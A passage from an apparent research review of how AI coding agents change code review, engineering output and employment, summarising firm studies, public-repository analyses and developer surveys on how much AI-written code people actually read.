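Developers don't seem to have split their changes into smaller ones to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Feature work and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of files per pull request did not change, so some of the additional lines may be wordier code. The researchers also could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and they did not measure what the code was worth to customers.

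The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, excluding staff time.

### What happened to 100 pull requests

By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because there were more active developers and each submitted more. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5.

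The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the earlier shares to 100 pull requests and the later shares to 310, because the company handled 3.1 times as many after the change.

| | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 100 | After, at the new volume of 310 |
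|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 21 | 65 |
| A person approved it silently | 50 | 47 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 32 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the other rows) | 19 | 84 | 260 |

Unlike the percentages, the last column shows that people commented on more pull requests than before, 65 instead of 39. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each did about as much commenting as before. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

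He et al. say that the load on each reviewer doubled, but they divided all pull requests, including those that no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. If we count only pull requests with a human review, the load rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

In the later period, at least 52 of every 100 pull requests received both automated and human review, and at most 16 received neither. Some of the reviewing went into work that the company never used. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which at the higher volume meant about five times as many unmerged pull requests.

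### Automatic approval and the queue

Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, in which software gives the required approval instead of a colleague. The study doesn't describe the rules for deciding which changes qualify, so it can't show whether the company took precautions like Meta's. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's RADAR also limits how many changes a single source can merge automatically in a day and lets engineers pause a source after an incident.

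Pull requests also took longer to merge for a time, as expected if review is the bottleneck. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

Waits later fell overall because fewer pull requests received a written human comment, not because reviewers had caught up. Among merged changes, the share with a commented review dropped from a peak of about 48% before the announcement to 21%. For pull requests that did receive a written human comment, the 90th-percentile wait rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

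AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The reviewers who did read them seem to have needed longer, though the pull requests labeled AI-written may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

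The revert rate stayed flat while human review declined. At 3.1 times the volume, a flat rate still means about three times as many reverts, but it is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The study also reports that AI-written pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning that they undid earlier work less often. This figure doesn't measure how often they were later reverted themselves.

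The researchers then checked whether authors soon had to repair the changes they merged. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which a defect in the earlier change shouldn't cause. The difference between the two is 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so these authors were busier in general, with no noticeable additional increase in repairs.

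This test is clever, but it compares AI-written changes with other changes after the announcement, when both received the same less thorough review. If less reading let more faults into both, the comparison would show no difference. The test also misses fixes by anyone other than the original author.

Neither measure would detect most of the harm that review is supposed to prevent. The researchers had no incident records, so a change that took the service down for an hour would not appear in either measure if an engineer fixed it by changing a setting. Gradual decay of the code is even harder to detect. If agents write the same date-handling routine in six places, nobody reverts any of them, and the problem appears a year later when a rule changes and someone updates only five. A team's loss of understanding leaves no record until an engineer has to repair code that nobody on the team has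 read. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out such harm.

### Redundant checking, or no checking

The company may have safely dropped checks that added little. Half of its pull requests were already getting approval without comments before the change, and a colleague who only clicks "approve" on a sound 35-line edit contributes nothing of use to later readers. Reviewers kept writing comments at the same pace, so they may have been choosing the changes that needed their attention and leaving the rest to software. Meta's automatically merged changes had few reverts and incidents, although Meta selected them for low risk.

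The same records could equally come from a company whose reviewers had stopped checking code carefully. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, and feature work and bug fixes grew most, so it is odd that reviewers more often made no comment. Reviewers who have more requests but no more time have to skim some of them. The automated reviewers were probably not good enough to make up for this. Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest model released during the study, and in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues it missed about two-fifths of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. The company's review bots may have used weaker models.

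Some of the thinning might have happened without AI agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same changes appeared in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes them to a wider trend. At the company, automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group to separate the two causes.

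The second reading better fits how the change happened. Human review shrank as the volume outgrew the reviewers, and the queue for commented reviews never returned to its old speed. Nothing in the study suggests that the company first established which checks were redundant. Most of them may still have been, depending on whether the 99 unread pull requests were spelling corrections or changes to how customers log in. The study doesn't report their risk. The company could find out by giving engineers enough time to review a random sample thoroughly and run the code.

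### Planning for reviewers as well as authors

He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan the writing of code. A company that sets a target for pull requests should also set targets for how many get a human review and how thorough those reviews are. It should decide in advance which changes may skip human review and track which code people no longer read. They also warn against judging a rollout by its first few months or by a single count, since the number of merged pull requests here showed the speed-up but not the shift in who was checking the work.

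To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests at the new volume, people would have had to comment on about 121 of them, nearly twice the 65 they did comment on, even after the pool of reviewers had grown by half. Buying an automated reviewer may not free up the time needed. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

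Other companies will probably see smaller gains in output. This one had unlimited tool budgets, many new repositories and a chief technology officer pushing for adoption, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. A firm that mostly maintains a 15-year-old product is closer to the company's older repositories, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The records also end in April 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models released since, which could write more code and review it better. Reviewers at other companies are probably strained too, because Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review became slower and heavier across hundreds of firms that adopted agents.

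## Review, output and employment across hundreds of software firms

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people read a shrinking share of the code as agents wrote more of it. In apparent contrast, Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, found that across hundreds of firms, reviews became slower and drew more comments after a firm adopted coding agents. Unlike most studies, their working paper also examines finished features and the number of people the firms employ.

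Two versions of the paper are in circulation, and their figures differ. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms through March 2026, while the November 14 version covers 655 firms through August 2026. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also gives the figure of 655. All the November figures here come from the summary in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The August figures come from Chen and Stratton's own text, except for some details about review, which come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI.

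### Comparing firms by when they adopted AI

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. It combines staff records, code activity from services such as GitHub, calendar entries, logs of AI tool use, and tickets from trackers such as Jira. In Jira, an issue is a ticket for one piece of work, and an epic groups the issues that make up a feature or project. The November version uses 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers, starting in January 2021.

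Chen and Stratton measure code by counting lines, commits and pull requests, and finished work by counting resolved issues and epics. An issue counts as resolved once its code is live in the product, so an unmerged pull request adds nothing to finished work.

Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare each adopter with firms that adopted later or not at all, using the same staggered difference-in-differences method as He and colleagues. They argue that the date of adoption depends heavily on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast the firm was going to grow. That is plausible, but a firm preparing a big launch might speed up approval, and the estimates would then attribute some of the launch's effect to the tool.

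The study counts a firm as an adopter even if some of its engineers don't use the tool. If 60% of a firm's engineers use an agent and each writes 50% more code, the firm's code rises by only 30%. Chen and Stratton think this is why their estimates are at the low end of recent research.

The paper estimates separate effects for agents and for assistants, which only suggest code in the editor or answer questions in a chat window. In the August version, assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. In the November version, assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues. Agents had much larger effects.

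| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Jira issues resolved | No significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

### A little more finished work

The two versions differ most in what they imply about finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, and Pipeline Mag and others concluded that agents produce more code but no more finished work. The November estimate is above that limit, so their conclusion is out of date. The estimate may have risen because the five extra months of data include better agents, or because firms needed time to learn how to use them. The November sample also has 63 fewer firms,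 which could have changed the result.

The number of resolved issues could also rise because issues got smaller, or stay the same even though they got bigger. For the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Even with the November figures, resolved issues grew much less than pull requests. A firm that used to open 100 pull requests and resolve 100 issues would now open about 136 and resolve about 114, which is 19% more pull requests per issue.

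Factors other than review could also be limiting the number of new features. Commenting on a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that requirements and design decisions may hold teams back, that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, and that cautious firms may use AI mostly for low-risk work such as old bugs. All of these could limit new features even without a shortage of reviewers, but they don't readily explain why review became so much slower.

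### More drafts sent back

In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once started. Longer waits alone reduce output only briefly. If approval takes three days instead of two, every change arrives a day later, but just as many arrive each month from then on. Output suffers if the queue keeps growing or if the same work has to go through review more often.

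According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found that the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% to 25%. For every 100 pull requests a firm used to open, reviewers sent back 13 and let 87 through unchanged. With 23% more pull requests and the higher share, they would send back about 31 and let about 92 through. Additional rework would therefore offset most of the additional pull requests, which fits the weak growth in finished work.

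The obvious explanation is that agents' drafts need more repair. In the August version, pull requests did not become significantly larger, so reviewers weren't sending them back just because each contained more code, although Jellyfish's earlier research did find 18% more code in AI-assisted pull requests. The economists' model allows for drafts that need more repair, because AI can change the quality of drafts as well as their number. If poor quality is the cause, the solution is better drafts, because hiring reviewers would only help with the extra review work.

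Firms may also have become stricter about review. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on that engineer's project, and he or she reviewed the engineer's work about once a week. Such a rule would lengthen the wait for approval even if agents wrote excellent code. Chen and Stratton interviewed only 21 engineers, so it is hard to know how common these rules are.

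The increase in comments may overstate the increase in human review, because software writes some of the comments. Pipeline Mag reports that by March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% increase in the August version includes those comments, and the tools wrote none before, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request.

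Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version, and the estimate was slightly negative. Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it, but withdrew the claim two days later after seeing these results. Woodruff now thinks that reviewers are catching the faults and that the slow review queue is a working safeguard. That is a reasonable interpretation for firms that finish more work with no more bug reports. However, bug reports cover only the faults that somebody chose to report, and the paper has no records of outages. Woodruff also suspects that companies paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

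### Engineers move from coding to review

In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. An engineer who had spent 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing would then spend about 15.5 and 7.2, so the extra review would take up only about half of the time saved on coding. It would take up all of that time if review had been about a third of the engineer's combined coding and review time before adoption. Sadowski and colleagues measured 3.2 hours of review a week at Google, which was probably well below a third.

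These figures are estimates, because Jellyfish's records don't include timesheets. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, each pull request received only about 6% more labour, but its review took 58.5% longer. Pull requests may therefore have spent much of the extra time waiting between rounds of comments. The estimates fit better with people reading more pull requests, with about as much effort on each as before, than with Woodruff's conclusion that the typical firm is "reading harder".

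Assistants had not shifted engineers' tasks away from coding. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier article by Chen and Stratton, examined the text of about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. They had a language model label a 1% sample by type of work, such as user interface changes or security, and trained a smaller model to label the rest. Coding tasks that need little knowledge of the company made up 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks before the firm had assistants and about 55% afterwards. Assistants sped up these tasks more than others, and firms seem to have responded by assigning slightly more of them rather than giving engineers more planning or design. The percentages are shares of tasks, not time, so engineers could still have spent less of their week coding.

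A firm can't increase review just by assigning more people to it. In the November version, reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff compares this with 17.2% for reviewers picked at random, but the two numbers add up to exactly 100, so the second may just be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. If only two of a firm's 50 engineers understand the billing system, those two determine how fast billing changes can pass review, and ten new engineers would add little until they had learned the system.

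Engineers learn a codebase largely by writing it, and they write less when agents write for them. Fewer people could therefore know a given piece of code even as more changes are made to it. It is uncertain how much this matters. Firms choose their reviewers, so the 82.8% may reflect a sensible habit more than a strict need, and an engineer new to the code could probably review a simple change well enough.

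### Slow and fast review to 2031

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. The plateau reflects the same kind of weak link as Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25.

The slow scenario is probably too pessimistic. Review agents improved quickly during 2026 in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, so review will probably improve before 2031. The fast scenario would be desirable only if quick reviews caught the faults that slow ones do. Woodruff worries that managers will see the gap between the two scenarios and speed up approval in the easiest way, by letting software approve more changes or by setting targets for merge times. Approval times would fall just as they would if engineers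 had become better at reviewing, and the company might not notice the difference for months.

### Why one company's reviews became thinner

The single company that He and colleagues studied has already moved partly in that direction. The share of its pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, whereas Chen and Stratton found more comments per pull request.

Chen and Stratton report how long review took and how many comments it produced, while He and colleagues counted how many pull requests people reviewed at all. Pull requests that people commented on also waited longer than before at the single company, and AI-written ones drew slightly more human comments than others. The studies differ most on the pull requests that nobody read, and the published averages across hundreds of firms provide little information about those.

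The comparisons also differ. The shares of reviewed code at the single company are before-and-after figures, whereas Chen and Stratton subtract the change at firms without agents. That could matter a great deal if review was becoming lighter everywhere. For example, comments per pull request might fall from 2 to 1.5 at firms without agents and rise from 2 to 2.1 at firms with them. The estimated effect of agents would then be a 40% increase, although comments at the adopting firms rose by only 5%.

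Awan found such a trend in open-source projects, with or without agents. The only large change linked to the agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, though testing also improved a little. A long description can help a reviewer understand a change, or make it easier to approve it without opening the code.

Automatic approval may explain the differing results better than any difference in method. By April 2026, the single company had automated review on 84% of its pull requests and let software approve some of them. Across the firms in Chen and Stratton's August version, Pipeline Mag reports, AI review tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. A firm that requires a colleague to approve every change must either let the extra changes wait or ask its engineers to review more. If software can approve changes, the queue can shrink without anyone reading the code.

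The single company was also unusual in having a productivity target and an unlimited tool budget, and a few companies like it would barely affect an average across 655 firms.

Part of the explanation may be how long a firm has used agents. The age of the studies alone doesn't explain the difference, since the November data run four months later than the single company's records. That company's queue grew through 2025 and shortened only in early 2026, when software was approving more of the changes. Other firms could also be moving from slow review to less review. Nobody has tested this, but it might be possible with Chen and Stratton's data, by grouping firms by time since adoption and by whether software can approve changes.

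### Employment at firms with agents

When an engineer moves from coding to review, agents replace human effort on one task without eliminating a job. To look for effects on jobs, Chen and Stratton counted all employees using LinkedIn profiles and engineers using workers active on Jellyfish. In the August version, they found no significant effect of agents on either count. Their estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment.

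The limit for engineers is loose enough that a firm with 200 engineers could have lost 27 of them without exceeding it. The tighter limit on total employment doesn't help much, because at many firms most employees aren't engineers. Where engineers make up a fifth of the staff, losing 13.8% of them would reduce total employment by only 2.8%.

The method would also miss any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If firms without agents stopped hiring junior programmers because they expected to buy agents soon, the two groups would look alike even though AI had reduced hiring at both. It is also impossible to tell from a headcount whether a firm has replaced its juniors with a smaller number of senior engineers and some other staff.

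### Young workers, interest rates and earlier over-hiring

Payroll records suggest that the youngest workers have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Firms adjusted mainly by employing fewer people rather than by paying less.

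A relative decline of 16% compares the change in employment in exposed jobs with the change in less exposed ones, and is not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If employment of young people grew by 10% in less exposed jobs and fell by about 8% in exposed ones, the relative decline would be 16%.

Total employment of developers can grow even while employment of the youngest developers falls. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports that after three years of AI use, the number of software developer jobs had kept growing, to a record level. If 100 of 1,000 developers are aged 22 to 25, and that group shrinks by 16% while the rest grows by 5%, the total rises to 1,029. One possible reason for such growth is that customers want more software when it becomes cheaper to produce.

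It is hard to tell how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and borrowing for new projects became more expensive. Many technology companies had also hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. A company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might hire none for years, and its payroll would look much the same as if AI were doing the work of new junior programmers.

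Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this problem by controlling for shocks to each firm. If higher interest rates make a firm cut all kinds of jobs equally, the cuts don't count as an effect of AI. But higher rates may affect some jobs more than others, and the control would not remove that difference. For example, a retailer short of money might cancel a new app, and with it the junior programmers' jobs, while keeping its junior shop staff.

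Excluding technology firms did not change the results, nor did excluding occupations that people can do remotely. Over-hiring at technology firms is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though banks and retailers may also have hired too many programmers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But those occupations may also involve more routine work, which firms might cut first for other reasons.

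Chen and Stratton's design is better at separating the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because rates changed for early and late adopters at the same time. But their limits cover engineers of all ages, and employment could fall sharply among the youngest while the overall change easily stayed within the 13.8% limit. Payroll records showing both a worker's age and the date the employer adopted AI would allow a stronger test.

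The payroll data also end too early to show much about agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Most of that growth came after the last month of data in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and that study's results mainly reflect chatbots and autocomplete.

### What AI companies' usage data count

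AI companies can see how people use their products almost immediately, while payroll studies take months. Some companies publish the shares of use that they class as "automation" and "augmentation". Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, counts a conversation with Claude as automation when the person hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation when the person works through a problem with the model, asks it to explain something or has it check their own work.

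These labels describe conversations, and a conversation is a small part of a job. The programmer in the postcode example gave the agent one instruction and got back a finished fix, so that exchange would count as automation. But the programmer still has a job, and a colleague now has a change to review. If an engineer spent a week discussing a design with a model, that would count as augmentation, even if the firm then decided it no longer needed to hire a second designer.

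The shares also leave out all the work people do without the product. If 60% of an engineer's conversations with a model are automation, those conversations could cover most of the working week or 20 minutes of it. The share can fall while the number of automated tasks rises if people also start asking the model more questions.

OpenAI's study of Codex, by Johnston and colleagues, uses different measures but has similar limits. It reports that more than 10% of users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. It also estimates how long requested tasks would take an experienced person. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This is good evidence that people are handing over larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show that the agents completed the work properly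 or that companies would otherwise have paid someone to do it.

Output volume is an even weaker guide to employment. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, tokens being the small units of text that models process. But an agent that rewrites the same file ten times produces far more tokens than one that gets it right the first time.

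Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, combined large surveys on chatbots in Denmark with official labour records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. Yet the estimates were precise and showed no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. This result may not hold for firms where agents write most of the code, because chatbots leave more of the work to the person than agents do.

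## How much AI-written work is read, from public code and from surveys

Most of the review records described so far belong to companies that let a few researchers see them. Anyone can count how many pull requests in public projects have a review, but the record consists of comments and approvals, and a person can read a change without leaving either. Researchers can also survey engineers about how closely they read, but the answers depend on the wording of the question and on who replies.

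### What public pull requests record

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. Most of these pull requests had no recorded review. The dataset also contained pull requests written by people for some of the projects, so the researchers could compare the two.

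| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both kinds | People's pull requests, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Some human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The second and third columns are almost the same. In projects where the dataset had both ag/ents' and humans' pull requests, people took part in reviewing the two about equally often. In the remaining projects, the published counts imply that 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and that people took part in reviewing only 10%. The headline figure of 61% therefore has more to do with the kind of project than with how reviewers treat agents.

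The researchers also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, including any that a reviewer had silently approved. This matters a lot because half of the pull requests at the company studied by He and colleagues were approved without comment even before the company introduced its productivity target.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave an agent instructions, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on people's. Someone who points out a particular fault may have read the code closely, but a person can tell an agent to rerun the tests without opening the code. The other comments aren't all judgements of the code either, since the researchers' "human review" category includes "thanks" and "lgtm".

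The dataset builds on a collection first published in 2025, and habits may have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of public projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the normal rate for people's pull requests, about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with another study, which found that individual reviewers approve more of agents' work and comment less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects require a review while each reviewer reads less closely.

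Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their results reverse with reasonable changes to the analysis. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author, as under GitHub's approval rule for Copilot.

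### An eight-point gap that depends on the weighting

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. This definition includes approvals without comments, which is one reason their rates are much higher than those of Duma and colleagues.

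From October 2025 to June 2026, AI pull requests had a lower review rate than others, with a median monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points. In June, the rates were 71.2% for AI pull requests and 78.8% for others. Weighting the results by contributors nearly eliminated the June gap, with rates of 78.1% and 78.2%.

The first pair of rates is calculated across all pull requests, so projects with more pull requests count for more. The second pair averages the projects' rates, giving more weight to projects with more regular developers. An invented example with two projects shows how the gap can disappear.

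| | Regular developers | AI pull requests reviewed | Other pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 18 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Small project | 2 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Pooled | | 100 of 150 (67%) | 328 of 420 (78%) |
| Weighted by developers | | 76% | 76% |

Each project reviews AI pull requests and other pull requests at the same rate. AI pull requests have a lower review rate in the pooled row because a third of them come from the small project, which reviews little, while only 5% of the others do. The weighted rate for both kinds is (18 × 80% + 2 × 40%) ÷ 20, or 76%.

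The pooled rate is the right one for estimating how much AI-written code was merged without review. The weighted rate is better for judging whether developers typically work in projects that review AI code less. Even if the weighted rates are equal, individual projects may treat the two kinds of code differently, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The "other" group also contains some AI code, since the researchers could identify AI-written pull requests only when the tool had left a trace, such as a label or a branch name. They found such traces in 17% of pull requests by spring 2026 and treat that figure as the minimum share written with AI.

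### Accounts that submit in bulk

Bodkin and colleagues analysed 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In June 2026 people reviewed 19.8% of these accounts' merged pull requests, or 43.9% with the contributor weighting. The researchers selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check what they submitted. Some of the pull requests may have been routine, such as updates to version numbers.

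These bulk accounts explain nearly all of the overall decline in review. According to the paper's monthly counts, people reviewed about 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the bulk accounts, the share barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.1%. People always reviewed the bulk accounts' pull requests less often than others, but those accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in spring 2026. Whether the decline is a problem depends on what the bulk accounts were merging.

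Outside the bulk accounts, human reviewers left fewer comments for the amount of code changed. By June 2026, comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with no trace of AI, and to 36% of that rate for AI ones. Much of the fall is because pull requests grew. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request went from about 370 changed lines to 600, or 770 for AI ones. The published figures imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell less, from about 1.45 to 1.1 for both kinds. The line counts include generated and copied files, which reviewers may reasonably skip.

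### Why public projects may not resemble firms

Many public projects belong to one person. If the owner asks an agent for a change and merges it, GitHub records no review by anyone else, whether the owner read every line or none. But at a firm that requires approval before merging, every merged change has an approval, even if nobody read it.

Maintainers of public projects also receive work from strangers, who may disappear after the merge, and they can leave that work unread for months. An engineer at a firm usually knows the author, can ask about the change later, and has a manager who wants it released. Some of these differences would lead firms to read more and others to read less, so it is hard to say whether firms or public projects read more.

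The organisations that Bodkin and colleagues studied are closer to firms, but they build AI and may be unusually willing to trust it. They may also treat their private code differently. Company telemetry suggests that review declines as AI use increases. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%.

### Who ran the surveys and what they asked

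LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, and 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. The results here come from Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*

In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Sponsored surveys tend to identify a bottleneck related to what the sponsor sells. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, concluded that the bottleneck had moved to debugging and understanding code. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, emphasised verification. The sponsors may all be partly right, but the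 choice of questions probably affects which problem looks largest.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has no review tool to promote, although it licenses its data for use in AI. Its *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries and included the question "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" Our World in Data notes that the question in earlier editions was about AI tools "in your development process". Someone who uses a chatbot only to write work emails could answer yes to the new question but not to the old one, so part of any change between years may come from the wording. Frequent users of the site are also more likely to see the survey, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

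Questions about checking differed considerably across three surveys. Sonar collected 1,149 responses in October 2025, according to its *2026 State of Code Developer Survey report*. The Stack Overflow answers are from an undated chart reposted by traeai.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| LeadDev | Whether developers manually review AI-generated code before merging it | 82% said most or all of it |
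| Sonar | Whether they check AI code before committing it | 48% said always |
| Stack Overflow | Whether they let agents complete tasks without their intervention | 36% said never, 24% rarely |

The first two results may be compatible, because a developer who skips one change in ten reviews "most" AI code but does not "always" check it. Sonar's figure is more worrying, because 96% of the same respondents did not fully trust AI code, according to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* In Stack Overflow's chart, "never" meant reviewing everything "before an agent makes any changes or accesses any files", which is stricter than ordinary code review, where people read the work after the agent finishes it.

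### Where answers and records agree or differ

LeadDev's 82% is consistent with a lot of code going unread. An engineer at the company He and colleagues studied could truthfully have said that developers reviewed most of its pull requests, even when nearly a third got no human review.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. People may also read that code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. But verifying the flags only catches false alarms, not the bugs the tool missed, which are the greater danger when the same agent writes and reviews the code.

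In LeadDev's survey, 38% of respondents said review had become slower since their organisation adopted AI, and 25% said it had become faster. Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews in the records of hundreds of firms.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, but the records match this claim less closely. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation once the automatic tests had passed. For a reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI version. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. Very few would accept security-sensitive changes from either. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so these gaps may exaggerate the effect of authorship.

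Only 19% of the practitioners said they apply the same conditions to AI and human changes before starting a review. But in public projects, people took part in reviewing both kinds about equally often, and in most of the labelling experiments, reviewers judged code similarly whether it was labelled as AI-written or human-written. Some respondents may have described how they think a careful reviewer should behave rather than what they do. Reviewers may also be stricter in ways that participation rates don't measure, which would be consistent with He and colleagues' finding that reviews of AI-written pull requests were slower.

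Few organisations seem to have settled how strictly to review AI code. In LeadDev's survey, 14% had clearly defined review standards and applied them consistently, 42% applied theirs inconsistently, and 42% left standards to each team. 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. CodeRabbit's chief executive described a clearer practice to Kerner, in which most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, and engineers who ship risky changes without requesting review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves.

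### A theory built from 3,100 opinions

Surveys can show what people say they do, but usually not why they do it. Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what practitioners had written publicly, collecting 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads. A language model labelled the claims in a sample of 3,100 and supported each label with a quotation. The researchers then manually built a causal model with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

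Much of the model depends on how closely people read. Agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to get through and reads less closely. Clean, conventional-looking code also makes reviewers less careful. Reviewers who read less closely catch fewer faults and learn less about the codebase, which makes the next review harder, so a team's poor reviews can lead to worse ones. Reviewers who are suspicious of AI code read more slowly and find more faults.

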